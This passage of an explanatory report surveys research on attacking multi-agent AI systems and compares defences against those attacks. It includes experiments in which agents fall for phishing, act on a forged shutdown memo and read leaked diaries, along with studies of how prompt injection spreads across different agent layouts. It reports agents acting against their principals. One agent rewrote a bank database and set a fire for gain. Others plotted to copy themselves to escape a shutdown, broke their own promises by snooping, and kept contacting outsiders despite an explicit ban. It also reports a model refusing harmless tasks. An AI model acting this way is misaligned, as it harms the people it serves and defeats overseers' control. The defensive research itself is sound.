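|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | Phishing in three waves | Messages and posts with a link, later with code in the text | Whether agents would open, run or keep what a stranger sent |
| 10 | Forged memo about a coming shutdown | A notice in the town hall's name, to all agents at once | Whether agents would check before acting |
| 13 | Leaked private notes | A search tool in five public places | Whether agents would use material they knew to be stolen |

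### Phishing that agents recognised

Each wave of phishing was harder to avoid than the one before. The first message came from an unknown sender and linked to a page outside the town. The second seemed to come from a resident sharing a guide for the community. The page promised free credits and supplied ready-to-run code. In the third wave, the researchers put the code in the message itself, which also exposed agents that had never clicked a link.

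Agents in all seven surviving towns identified the threat and warned their neighbours. The warnings did little to protect the Gemini town, where all ten agents came into contact with the attack. One found code that could rewrite the town's database and used it to raise its own balance. Three days later the same agent burned down the bank, reasoning that the resulting error would create new money, roughly as the attacker's page had suggested. The town's money went to accounts the attacker had named, and internal data went to an outside server.

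The phishing may not have deceived this agent. The page promised credits, and the agent got them, at the town's expense. That is closer to bribery than to a fake login page, and being better at spotting scams might not have stopped the agent. It is also unclear whether the phishing caused the fire. Agents on an earlier Gemini model committed 683 crimes in the first experiment, when nobody was attacking them, so an agent in this town might have set a fire anyway. The agent's stated reason points to the page, but an agent's account of its own behaviour can be wrong.

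In a more unusual event in the same town, one resident correctly named the attack within minutes and later copied the attacker's style to trick other residents out of money. In the earlier experiments, worms spread because their text contained instructions to copy it, and false claims spread because honest agents repeated them. This scam spread because an agent understood it and reused it for its own gain. Residents could then meet the scam without seeing the original message, so filtering out the attacker's text would not have protected them.

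Emergence AI concludes that the agents' actions were disconnected from their reasoning. A model would correctly identify the attack, then open the link, run the code or save the content anyway. Researchers have measured the same recognition-action gap in single agents.

But counting by town can produce much the same picture without any agent contradicting itself. Suppose that 30% of agents recognise the phishing and a different 10% act on it. The chance that a town of ten contains at least one agent of each kind is

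$$1 - 0.7^{10} - 0.9^{10} + 0.6^{10} \approx 0.63$$

In about 63% of towns, at least one agent would then recognise the attack and another would fall for it, even though no agent acted on something it had recognised. There would be an 82% chance that all seven towns contained at least one agent that recognised it, so "seven out of seven" is compatible with fairly poor recognition by individuals. Properly measuring the gap between recognising an attack and resisting it would require counting the agents that identified the phishing and then ran the code themselves, as in the study of scam websites.

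Better distribution of warnings should help if the agents that acted had never read them, but agents that had read or written the warnings would need a different remedy.

### Attack content that came back

None of the towns removed the traces of the campaign afterwards. Similarly, in the worm experiments on OpenClaw, no agent deleted the malicious instructions from its own file over five restarts.

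In the Mistral town, three agents went further and copied the attacker's code into their long-term notes, including the part that rewrote the database and the address for sending out stolen data. They filed it as valuable technical documentation. Human security teams routinely keep samples of attacks too, but they label them as malicious and store them where nobody will run them by accident. To an agent reading these notes a week later, the code would look like its own reference material, and in debate experiments by Batra and colleagues, agents gave a text much more weight when it was labelled as their own earlier answer.

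About 46 hours after the campaign ended, an agent in the Gemini town found the attacker's link in an old message and tried to open it again, saying it wanted to discover the system's secrets. The page was offline by then, so nothing happened.

The town was lucky rather than resilient, because the experimenters had taken the page down. A real attacker could leave a page running for months or replace its contents with something worse. Stored links are particularly hard to check because someone who inspects the agent's memory sees only an address, and the content at that address can change after the inspection.

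Delayed reactivation also makes the length of a test matter a great deal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the three Mistral agents has a 2% chance per day of pulling up the saved code and using it. Nine days passed between the end of the campaign and the end of the run. The chance of at least one reuse in that time is

$$1 - 0.98^{3 \times 9} \approx 42\%$$

Over 30 days it would be 84%. On these assumptions, a 16-day experiment would more likely than not record no reuse, even though reuse within a month was probable. An evaluation that ended with the third wave would have missed the retried link.

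This was a single attempt by one agent, so it doesn't show how common such retries are. None of the seven towns had removed the attack's traces, so a retry remained possible in all of them.

### A forged memo

On day ten, all the agents received a notice in the name of their town's administration. It claimed that human lawmakers were organising to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town and everyone in it. The agents could have checked this claim using their live news and internet access, but no agents in any town did so before they began to act.

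The Gemini town reacted most dramatically. Within minutes its agents switched to what they treated as survival mode. They imagined a parallel world to which they could copy themselves before the servers went down, and agreed to cross over together at 8 p.m. No such world existed, and nobody tried to build one. The agents made the forged memo the basis of official policy 78 minutes after it appeared, when they passed their first constitutional amendment, which needed the support of 70% of living agents. They then passed five more, including a unanimous decision to dissolve the central bank.

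If a warning might be true, it can be reasonable to take a small precaution, such as making a backup, before investigating. But dissolving the bank was not a small precaution, and it had no obvious use against a server shutdown. Even an emergency wouldn't explain why days passed without anyone in the town looking into the claim.

The residents made up the parallel world themselves, adding a second falsehood to the one in the memo. By the time they were planning to move there, someone would have had to correct the memo and also tell them that the parallel world did not exist.

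### A correction that did not take hold

The DeepSeek town did much better at first. Several agents there investigated, and 2 hours and 45 minutes after the memo they published a correction saying that no shutdown law had passed. But over the next five days, nearly all that remained of the run, agents there referred to the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times, including 56 times by the agent that had posted the correction.

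Split evenly among the town's ten agents, 500 references would be 50 each, so the agent that wrote the correction kept treating the threat as real about as often as the average resident, assuming all ten were still active. What it had established on day ten seems to have had little influence on what it wrote later.

The false belief persisted, but it probably did not dominate the agents' activity. The experiment used more than 850,000 model calls across all the towns, an average of roughly 7,000 per town per day. If each reference to the threat came from a separate call, and the DeepSeek town was about as busy as the others, the threat appeared in around 1.4% of that town's calls.

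The correction may have failed partly because it had to spread from the few agents that had done the checking, while the memo reached every agent at once. Qubit reports that the correction did not spread far enough. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, sending a correction to every agent worked much better than adding refutations to the web.

The corrector was also outnumbered. The opinion formula from the section on honest agents gives a rough idea of what one dissenter can do. Take ten agents, nine of which start out certain that the threat is real, and give them the same weights as before. If the tenth never stops denying it, the others' shared belief settles where

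$$x = 0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{8x}{9} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.79$$

This reverses the earlier example, in which one persistent liar among nine honest agents raised their belief from 0 to 0.21. The formula treats true and false claims the same way, so one persistent corrector lowers belief from 1 by the same amount. The real corrector wasn't persistent, so the formula would predict an even smaller effect.

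Memory is a likely reason for the relapse, though the experiment did not test its effect separately. Agents had spent almost three hours discussing the shutdown by the time the correction appeared, and each of those conversations could have left an entry in a log or diary. Adding a later entry that no law exists does not delete the earlier ones. An agent that retrieves its notes on the town's future may find several about the threat and none about the correction.

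Some of the 500 references may reflect an incomplete correction more than a stubborn belief. The memo said that lawmakers were preparing a shutdown, and the correction said that no law had passed, so both could be true. An agent that had read the correction could still reasonably worry about a law in preparation, particularly since, as Barkley notes, the heads of several AI companies have called for slowing the development of the most advanced systems. A clearer correction would have said that the memo was forged and that the town hall had not sent it.

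Agents in the Claude town took two days to publicly refute the memo, and by then other ideas and plans had formed around the invented threat. The DeepSeek town would look far more resilient if researchers measured only the time to the first correction, but its residents' later behaviour suggests that the faster correction helped less than it seems.

### Private notes left open

After the phishing and the memo, which had tested whether agents could judge what was genuine, the last shock tested their restraint. On day 13, a search tool appeared in five public places, and any agent could use it to read the others' private diaries and notes. The agents were openly told that the material came from a breach.

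In the Gemini town, nine of the ten agents ran 185 searches between them. One agent ran 140 of these, and the other eight averaged fewer than six each. The total therefore exaggerates how much snooping there was across the town, but the number of agents involved is still high.

The Qwen town had fewer reported incidents, but they were stranger. One agent announced that it would not read other agents' notes because integrity mattered more, then searched them six times for secrets and blackmail material. Another read a fellow resident's diary and wrote itself a note saying that the real abuse was deciding to use the leak, rather than the leak itself, and that it would not do so. Shortly afterwards, it repeated the search on the same resident.

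No agent in the GPT town read another agent's notes. The agents ran eleven searches, all apparently to learn what had leaked about themselves. Six minutes after the leak, one agent publicly promised not to look for blackmail material in the others' diaries. Another offered two credits to anyone who could prove that a resident had based a vote or a decision on leaked material.

The Qwen agents showed a moral version of the recognition-action gap when they publicly promised to follow the rule and then broke it. In the GPT town, agents kept the promise, and the reward gave other residents a reason to watch for violations. It is unclear whether the reward or the early post made a difference, because GPT-5.5 agents might have behaved just as well without either. Researchers could test the post's effect by restarting the town from just before the leak, with the post removed in some of the copies.

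### One run per town

Emergence AI ran each town only once and warns that the results cannot show how often any of this would happen. At 95% confidence, a failure that does not occur in a town's only run could still have a true chance as high as 95%, and one that does occur could have a true chance as low as 5%. The contrast between the GPT and Gemini towns on day 13 could reflect a real difference between the models or just which agent happened to post first.

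Akkil and colleagues, who developed the platform, observe that coordination over long periods tends either to stabilize or to fail outright, with little in between. If so, a model could produce a disciplined town in one run and a chaotic one in the next, and their average would not accurately describe either run.

Findings that all seven towns share are better supported. All seven acted on the memo before checking it. If a fraction $p$ of such towns would do this, and the towns can be treated as independent tests, the probability of seven out of seven is $p^7$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 65%. The true share is therefore probably above 65%. This estimate applies to towns with this platform, this memo and these ten profiles, and is weak evidence about an office where agents process invoices. But the result does suggest that failure to check is a common weakness rather than a defect of one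 model.

One town per model is not enough to establish which models are safer or how safety relates to capability. Satya Nitta, Emergence's co-founder and chief scientist, told La Nación (*En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, 2026) that the company had assumed more capable models would be safer, and that the gap between capability and safety surprised him most. The mixed town makes ranking the models even harder, because some agents that had committed dozens or hundreds of harmful acts a day among copies of themselves almost stopped doing so there.

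The shocks also came one after another in the same towns. By day 13, the Gemini agents had already been through a robbery, a fire and a supposed death sentence, which may partly explain their eagerness for other agents' secrets. Every surviving town went through the same sequence, so there is no unattacked town to compare them with.

Emergence AI designed the environment to expose weaknesses. It offered free credits to agents that faced deletion without them, and gave the agents tools for theft and arson. It also gave them enough access that code from a web page could alter the bank's records. Few companies would knowingly build a payment system that way. But real attackers look for people who need money and for systems with too much access, so the set-up is harsh without being absurd.

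Emergence AI recommends building protection into the system around the agents and relying less on their judgement. Under its proposal, agents would be unable to run code from outside, pay an unknown address or save a stranger's text in their notes. The company has a commercial interest in the result because, as Qubit points out, it sells services to businesses based on this approach. Each of the three limits would have blocked something that happened in the Gemini or Mistral town. But no town ran with the limits in place, so the experiment provides much stronger evidence of the problem than of the proposed solution.

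An unrelated episode in the Claude town is the closest thing to a test of whether hard limits work better than instructions. Agents there began contacting people outside the simulation and continued through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. They stopped when the researchers removed their ability to do so. This suggests that hard limits work better, but the episode involved no attacker and also happened only once.

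Outsiders can check part of this. Qubit describes the data as public, but SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports that by late September Emergence AI had released the agent profiles, configuration files and interactive replays, and had announced but not yet released the full record of tool calls. Without that record, outsiders can't easily recount the 500 references or establish which agents ran the attacker's code after recognising it.

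Even the full record may be hard to read. According to La Nación, the share of messages that the researchers could not understand rose during the first days to about 55% in the Gemini town and more than 40% in the Claude town. The phishing began in the same period, so a reader could easily miss warnings and signs that an agent had taken up the scam. The count from the DeepSeek town is less affected, since about 20% of messages there were unreadable. In the Mistral and Qwen towns, the share mostly stayed below 5%.

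### Twenty researchers and six agents with real mailboxes

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Sap and colleagues replaced the scheduled shocks with human attackers who could improvise. They put six agents on a live Discord chat server and gave them email accounts, files that persisted between sessions and unrestricted command-line access. They told the agents to help any researcher who asked. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents however they liked. Some made ordinary requests, and others impersonated owners, planted malicious instructions or tried to manipulate the agents in conversation.

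The study lists ten security vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. These totals cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because researchers looking for weaknesses will repeat and refine whatever seems promising, and a count of distinct vulnerabilities does not show how many attempts each one took.

Shapira and colleagues describe an attacker who successfully impersonated an agent's owner by copying the owner's display name and messaging the agent in a new private channel. Discord users can choose their display names, but each account has a fixed identifier, so the agent could have exposed the fraud by comparing identifiers. The new channel probably helped the attacker too, because it contained no earlier conversation with the real owner. Other impersonation attempts against the same kind of agent failed, which suggests that its defence depended on the circumstances of the approach,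 and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one approach that works.

The forged memo in Emergence World 2 also relied on impersonation, in this case of the town hall, but agents could have checked its claim against the news. A request from a supposed owner, such as to delete a file, usually contains no claim to check, so agents have to verify that the owner sent it.

The six agents also passed unsafe practices to one another, and in a separate case one agent warned another. Both happened because the agents could talk and tended to take one another's messages seriously. Cutting off communication between them would have stopped the unsafe practices from spreading, but it would also have prevented the warning.

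Mutual warnings prevented most of the fraud in the simulation by Ren and colleagues, but warnings failed to prevent the theft or the fire in the Gemini town. One possible reason is that the simulated users had nothing to gain from a fraudster's offer once they knew what it was, while an agent in the Gemini town could become richer by ignoring the warning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but researchers could easily do so by running the same phishing campaign twice, once with code that pays the agent and once with code that pays only the attacker.

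Shapira and colleagues used real tools, and their agents leaked real data, so the failures are harder to dismiss as role-play than arson in a simulated town. But their set-up was also permissive. The agents had to help whoever asked and could run any command, which left them almost no grounds for refusing a stranger. Shapira (2026) adds that the agents had no explicit training against attacks in this environment. The six cases of safe behaviour are informative because the agents had little help from their instructions.

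## Which architectures resist best?

No arrangement of agents is the most resistant to every attack. A central orchestrator can roughly halve the success rate of commands planted in outside data, but an attacker who controls the orchestrator can direct all the other agents. Resistance also depends on the type of content, since a chain of agents tends to garble an attacker's instructions but carries a plausible error through to the final result.

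### Five structures and a prediction

In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next, as in the invoice firm. In a star, a central orchestrator assigns tasks to workers and collects their results, and the workers don't contact one another. A hierarchy adds managers between the top agent and the workers. In a fully connected group, every agent can message every other. In a debate, several agents answer the same question and read one another's answers, and a vote or a judge determines the final answer.

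An outside attack usually enters through an agent that reads web pages, files or mail. To predict how far it gets, suppose each structure has ten agents, the attacker's text survives each handoff with probability 0.7, and the target is as far from the entry point as possible.

| Structure | Easiest way in | Handoffs to the target | Chance of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | The first agent | 9 | 4% |
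| Hierarchy with three managers and six workers | A worker that reads outside content | 4 | 24% |
| Star | A worker that reads outside content | 2 | 49% |
| Fully connected group | Any agent that reads outside content | 1 | 70%, plus indirect routes |
| Debate | Any debater, or a source they all read | 1 | 70%, but it must then win the vote or persuade the judge |

On this reasoning, the chain is the safest structure and the fully connected group is the most exposed. But the model leaves out honest agents that object or send a correct version, and attacks that start in the middle or at the top. Yang and colleagues credit the 2024 study NetSafe with showing that topology affects how far an attack reaches. Later studies have tested which structures resist which attacks.

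### The results side by side

The main studies used different attacks. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one worker in a team produce faulty work. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) presented a benchmark of six attacks, from planted text to colluding agents, on teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) planted text on web pages and in files and tried to reach an agent that could run commands.

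Two of the studies each tested only one basic structure. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) attacked a pipeline of ten agents in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) put lying agents among a leader agent's advisors in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*. The table also includes one system from the benchmark by Nöther and colleagues. Rows are comparable only within a study, because the studies measured different outcomes.

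| Structure | Attack | Models | Outcome | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | One worker makes errors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Performance down 23.7% | Huang and colleagues |
| Two-way group | Same | Same | Down 10.5% | Same |
| Workers under a judge or critic | Same | Same | Down 5.5% | Same |
| Star | Planted text aimed at a privileged agent | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 | 64% success | Liang and colleagues |
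| Tree | Same | Same | 61% | Same |
| Ring | Same | Same | 57% | Same |
| Chain | Same | Same | 54% | Same |
| Mesh | Same | Same | 51% | Same |
| Orchestrator | Planted text in what agents retrieve | Ten models | 27% success | Kavathekar and colleagues |
| Fixed speaking turns | Same | Same | 56% | Same |
| Agents choose who goes next | Same | Same | 52% | Same |
| Ten-agent pipeline | Planted text | GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 | 61–72% success | Bappy and colleagues |
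| Central planner | Rogue member | Qwen3 | 20% success | Nöther and colleagues |
| Central planner | Corrupted tool output | Qwen3 | 74% | Same |
| Leader with two advisors | Liar speaks first | GPT-4o mini | Leader misled in 30% of trials | Wiesmeier and colleagues |
| Leader with two advisors | Liar speaks second | GPT-4o mini | 0% | Same |

### Instructions fade in a chain, but errors don't

The predicted order is partly right for attackers who need to get an instruction through. Liang and colleagues built five topologies in three existing frameworks and ran about 1,800 attacks on each topology. The target agent could run commands and change files but received messages only from other agents. Among the chain, tree and star, attacks succeeded least often in the chain and most often in the star, as predicted. The differences were far smaller than predicted, partly because the attackers had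 worked out the layout and planned a route through it.

Attackers did much better when they knew the layout. With GPT-4o and a harmless goal, their success rate averaged 53% when the text followed a planned route and 17% when it spread blindly. The gap between the star and the mesh also shrank, from 12 percentage points to 3. But keeping the layout secret is weak protection, since the researchers could reconstruct the layouts almost completely from outside the system.

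A longer route gives agents more chances to reword or drop an instruction. The researchers also attacked two real applications, one for research and one for stock trading, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios. One attack failed because the application rewrote its incoming data as a table of stock indicators, and little of the attacker's text survived.

Errors behave differently. Huang and colleagues tested six existing systems, two of each type. Without telling the other agents, they either rewrote one worker's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or had a separate model corrupt a fifth of the lines in that worker's messages. In a three-agent chain that wrote code, the share of correct programs fell from 76% to 43% with the first method and 41% with the second.

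The two results are compatible. An instruction must reach a later agent in a form it will obey, whereas a wrong line of code or a false account number only has to be passed on. Agents in a chain also tend to see only one version of the work. Huang and colleagues attribute the success of the hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same sub-task. If they are right, the protection comes from the duplicated work, and a hierarchy in which every worker has a different job would lack it.

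The size of the hierarchy's advantage is uncertain. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems, not the 5.5% reported elsewhere. Also, one chain and one two-way system did only coding, where errors did the most damage, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. Depending on how the researchers averaged the results, this difference could have made the hierarchies look better than they are. Performance fell by 22.6% in coding and 4.7% in translation, so the task mattered about as much as the structure.

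Adding reviewers to the end of a chain may not protect it. The pipeline that Bappy and colleagues attacked included a reviewer, a critic and a validator, but after a successful attack it recovered the correct result at most 22% of the time. Planted text travelled through four to six handoffs. A pipeline isn't necessarily resistant just because an attack doesn't travel far. A false signal that the task was already finished travelled through fewer than two handoffs, but it succeeded 81% to 86% of the time because the pipeline stopped before its checks had run.

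### What a hub filters and what it spreads

The evidence in favor of an orchestrator comes mainly from attacks that use planted text. In tests by Kavathekar and colleagues, these attacks succeeded about half as often with an orchestrator as with fixed speaking turns. The difference was clearest with GPT-4o, where they succeeded 8% of the time with an orchestrator and 50% with fixed turns. The orchestrated team also completed 79% of harmless tasks, compared with 49% for the team with fixed turns, so the attacks didn't fail simply because the orchestrated team was less capable.

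For some other models, the orchestrator's advantage is harder to interpret. Planted text succeeded against Mixtral 48% of the time with an orchestrator and 74% with fixed turns, but the orchestrated team also completed far fewer harmless tasks (30% compared with 69%). The attacks may have failed more often because the team was worse at completing tasks in general.

Even with GPT-4o, the team of agents rarely refused. A model that judged the logs classified 2% of the orchestrated cases as refusals and 90% as failed attempts. The orchestrator seems to have prevented agents from completing the attack more than it recognised the attack. This protection is useful, but an attacker who learned how the orchestrator assigns work might succeed more often.

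An orchestrator gave no such protection when the command was part of the user's own request. Those attacks succeeded 82% of the time with an orchestrator, 79% with fixed turns and 68% when agents chose who went next. This is probably because the orchestrator receives the request as its assignment and plans the work around it.

The benefit also depends on the software. Kavathekar and colleagues ran central and sequential set-ups in a second framework, CrewAI, and reported nearly equal safety scores of 37 and 36. But a small Llama model that scored very high in CrewAI distorts both averages. Without it, the scores are 30 and 27, compared with 31 and 21 for the same six models in AutoGen, the framework used for the other tests. An orchestrator was therefore safer by about 4 points in CrewAI and 10 in AutoGen. The researchers suggest that CrewAI's sequential teams did comparatively well because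 the framework assigns tasks to agents in advance.

The hub becomes a liability when the attacker controls it. In tests by Nöther and colleagues, the most effective attackers were the agents that plan and delegate, such as the chief editor in a newsroom and the CEO in a software team. Specialists such as weather agents and web browsers were the least effective and were also harder to manipulate. Other agents probably comply more readily with a planner because its role is to give orders, while the same request from a weather agent is unusual. In opinion experiments by Abedini and colleagues, a lying agent also changed far more answers from the centre of a star network than from its edge.

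Huang and colleagues found the same tendency, but their evidence is weaker. In two coding systems, a faulty agent that gave instructions did more damage than one that carried them out. The differences of 4 and 5 percentage points, or seven to eight of the 164 programming problems, could be due to chance. In their main comparison, the judge or critic at the top was never the faulty agent, so the good result for hierarchies applies only to faulty workers.

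How well a system resists an attack can depend on where the attack enters. The personal assistant in the benchmark by Nöther and colleagues has a central planner. With three models (Command-R, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3), it was the most resistant of the four tool-using systems to a rogue member, but the least resistant to corrupted tool output containing an instruction for one agent to give another an order. The software team also has a central agent but mostly resisted the corrupted tools, so having a central agent doesn't fully explain the assistant's weakness.

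### More links carry corrections too

In the tests by Liang and colleagues, the mesh was the least vulnerable of the five topologies, contrary to the prediction about dense networks. The shortest route to the target took three handoffs, so the mesh was not fully connected, and the result doesn't show that a fully connected network would be safe. Still, three handoffs alone would not make the mesh safer than a long chain.

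Liang and colleagues suggest that redundant messages give agents more chances to dilute or filter the attacker's text. Dense connections also seem to help defenders. The team's prototype defence, which restricts agents that look untrustworthy, blocked 97% of attacks in the mesh and 92% in the ring, but they tested it on only one framework, with GPT-4o.

Extra links help when honest agents have correct information to send. If four agents know a supplier's real account number, connecting them to the payer gives it four chances to notice a false one, but if nobody knows the real number, the false one just spreads through the same links. This fits the earlier debate experiments, in which discussion strengthened whichever version was already ahead. Links to clean agents don't help in the same way against worms, because an agent that ignores a worm sends out nothing that would cure the others.

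More participants can also make a group indecisive. In the Hamburg study, leaders with five or six advisors often reached no decision within the time allowed. Two liars on their own misled the leader less often than one did, perhaps because they supported each other too obviously.

### How much of this is structure?

Liang and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered slightly more than the topology. On average, attacks succeeded 66% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50% against GPT-4o, a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap was 13 points between the star and mesh topologies and less than 5 between frameworks. The models tested are old by now, so the gaps could be different today.

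Bappy and colleagues conclude the opposite, that vulnerability comes from the architecture and hardly at all from the model. Their evidence is that success rates differed less between three models than between four types of attack. But they tested only one architecture, so they compared attacks rather than architectures, and each attack had its own definition of success. Their formula for the success rate has no term for the model because it assumes that an attack succeeds whenever the pipeline lacks the relevant check. The experiment does show that a pipeline without such checks can be highly vulnerable with any of the three models.

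The Hamburg study held the basic structure fixed and varied almost everything else. A leader had to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe, and a lying advisor supplied a wrong friction factor, which reduces the answer from 0.32 to 0.125 pascals. With 30 trials per set-up, the share of misled leaders ranged from 0% to 100%:

- **Role prompts.** The leader was misled in 43% of trials when its instructions warned of misleading advice, and in all of them without the warning. The warning had a cost, because leaders with only honest advisors kept looking for a liar and often reached no decision.
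- **Model.** GPT-4o and o3-mini were never misled as leaders. Rejecting the lie was not enough to get the right answer, though, and GPT-4o's answer was correct only 62% of the time.
- **Speaking order.** With one honest advisor and one liar, the leader was never misled if the honest one spoke first. If the liar spoke first, the rate was 30%, or 47% in another part of the paper.
- **Labels.** When a liar spoke first and last among three advisors, hiding who had said what raised the rate from 27% to 77%.

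Becker and colleagues found the opposite effect of speaking order in debates, where a misinformed agent had more influence when it spoke last. The difference may be because the Hamburg leader could settle on an answer after hearing one advisor, while the debates ended with a vote after everyone had spoken. If so, whether speaking first or last is an advantage depends on when the decision is made.

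These comparisons score one task at a time and largely leave out memory. Shared memory could change the ranking because it connects agents that the topology keeps apart. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, where every agent searched the same web, topology made little difference to how many agents accepted a false claim. A chain whose agents all read the same notes may likewise spread a false claim as widely as a fully connected group.

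Studies also label the same structure differently. Huang and colleagues class Camel, a system in which two agents talk back and forth, as flat, while Liang and colleagues call it a star. Huang and colleagues class debate as hierarchical because a judge decides, but the benchmark by Nöther and colleagues classes it as sequential because the agents speak in a fixed order. A designer should therefore look at who reads, checks and decides what, rather than rely on the label.

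### Does mixing models help?

In theory, it depends on whether the attacker has to fool most of the agents or only one. Suppose that a forged document fools each of three agents 20% of the time. If the agents are copies that always respond alike, it fools all three 20% of the time. If they are different models whose errors are independent, the chances are

$$P(\text{at least two fooled}) = 3(0.2)^2(0.8) + 0.2^3 \approx 10\%$$

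$$P(\text{at least one fooled}) = 1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

Mixing models halves the risk of a fraudulent payment if the agents vote on payments. But if each agent can make a payment alone, mixing more than doubles the risk, because the attacker needs only one model with the right weakness. Both effects would be smaller for models that share training data or read the same source.

There is little direct evidence on this question. The closest is the Hamburg result for stronger leaders. The study describes changing the leader's model, so the liar was probably still the weaker GPT-4o mini. The result would then support having the strongest model make the decision, but it doesn't show that mixing models helps in itself. A strong leader facing an equally strong liar might do worse.

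Huang and colleagues offer indirect evidence that debaters running on copies of one model can fail to reconsider their answers. Adding errors to one debater's messages sometimes improved the group's results, by up to 12.1% when GPT-3.5 agents judged the quality of texts. The researchers think such debaters tend to repeat themselves, and that a conspicuous error pushes them to reconsider. In other cases, an agent asked to fix the planted error also fixed a real one nearby. Using different models might produce some of this disagreement without planted errors, but the study didn't test that.

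In Emergence World 2, some agents that had behaved badly among copies of themselves almost stopped doing so in a town with a mix of models, but there was only one such town. A proper test would run the same attack on the same structure and compare a mixed team with uniform teams, one for each model in the mix. Without all of those uniform teams, the mixed team could look better just because it contains one strong model.

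### Safe agents in an unsafe system

Even with a carefully chosen structure and models, a system can have vulnerabilities that arise only when its agents interact. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can email anyone but cannot read the records. Each is safe when tested alone, but if the first answers the second's questions, together they can leak the customer list.

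Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways interaction between agents can relate to a failure. It may add nothing, because a lone agent would have failed in the same way. It may make an existing weakness more likely to cause harm, or more damaging when it does. It may create a failure that no agent could have produced alone, like the leak. Or the failure may concern something that exists only between agents, such as a fair vote.

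To tell these apart, researchers can remove the connection and run the attack again. If the leak stops when the two agents can't talk, their interaction was necessary. One study in the survey split harmful requests into harmless-looking fragments and tested them singly and together, which isolated the effect of combining them. Evaluating attacks such as vote-rigging requires a comparison that keeps the group and varies how its members interact, but only 12 of the 36 evaluations of such attacks included one.

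Liang and colleagues provide an apparent example of groups being safer than single agents, which the survey's argument doesn't rule out. Two existing attacks succeeded 37% to 77% of the time on single agents but never got any of the three multi-agent frameworks to carry out a harmful action. However, the attacks on single agents had easier goals, such as getting the agent to click a malicious pop-up, while those on the groups required actions such as deleting a file. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the group structure helped.

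Designers need to trace the possible routes from outside content to a harmful action, including routes through shared notes and borrowed permissions, because approving each agent separately is not enough. In the customer-list example, a ban on direct messages would fail if both agents could use the same notebook. Tracing these routes is harder when agents can join or leave the system, and there is little evidence about such systems. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 kept the membership fixed and the other two allowed only limited additions.

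## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

An attack on a group of agents has to reach an agent, influence it and lead to an action. Many attacks also spread to other agents or persist in memory. Defenders can interrupt any of these steps. The best results so far come from systems that prevent untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. In one benchmark, these systems cut the success rate of planted instructions to zero, but the agents completed noticeably fewer tasks. False claims are harder to stop because they can succeed without changing what an agent does.

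Yang and colleagues point out that blocking one step is not enough if another route leads to the same harm. For example, a mail filter will not catch a false account number that arrives in a shared document.

### At entry

Sender authentication checks that a message came from the address or account it names. It would stop an email that forged Norvik Paper's address. But the fake invoice came from an address one letter off, and an attacker who owns the lookalike domain can authenticate mail from it. To catch it, the firm would also have to compare the sender with a list of known suppliers. This takes little time, but it delays the first message from any legitimate new sender. An attacker can still pass both checks by taking over a real supplier's mailbox.

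Inside a system, agents can compare fixed account identifiers instead of display names. Yang and colleagues also describe credentials that tie each delegated task to the user's original intent. These defences work only if every handoff is checked, and there are few measurements of how much they help agent populations.

Input screening puts a checker in front of the agents. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) tests several checking agents, arranged either in a chain or under a coordinator. Without the checkers, attacks succeeded 30% of the time on ChatGLM and 20% on Llama 2, both old models. None of 400 attempts succeeded once the checkers were added. But the attempts were variations on 55 distinct attacks, and zero successes in 55 independent tests would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 5%.

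Screening is much less effective when attackers adapt. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) cites evidence that adaptive attacks get past filters at least 85% of the time, and argues for defences that an attacker can't defeat by rewording a prompt. Each language-model check also delays the work by at least one model call.

### Training and warnings

Developers can train a model to give the user's instructions priority over text it reads. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compared five models without any outside defence. They split AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attack cases on each model. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Training probably explains much of the difference between the two GPT models, but they differ in other ways too. A low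 attack success rate can also reflect a model's limited ability. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks.

Training can make a model too cautious. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It completed 69% of them in the undefended set-up, so the refusals were probably counted across more than one set-up. They suspect that the model recognised a benchmark known for prompt injection. If so, it might refuse less often in ordinary work.

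This test used fixed attacks, and adaptive ones still get through, as Gray Swan's trained attacker did against Opus 5. In tests by Tan and colleagues, adaptive phishing emails also fooled most of the models that had handled old emails perfectly.

Warnings are very easy to add, but their effects vary widely. 1Password's security advice prevented nearly all critical failures, while agents told to stop and reflect on scam sites still leaked data about half the time. Warnings can also slow a group down, as one slowed the leaders in the Hamburg engineering study. Advice that names a specific check, such as reading the web address, seems more useful than a general call for caution, but an attacker who knows the advice also knows which check to get around.

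### Limiting what agents can do

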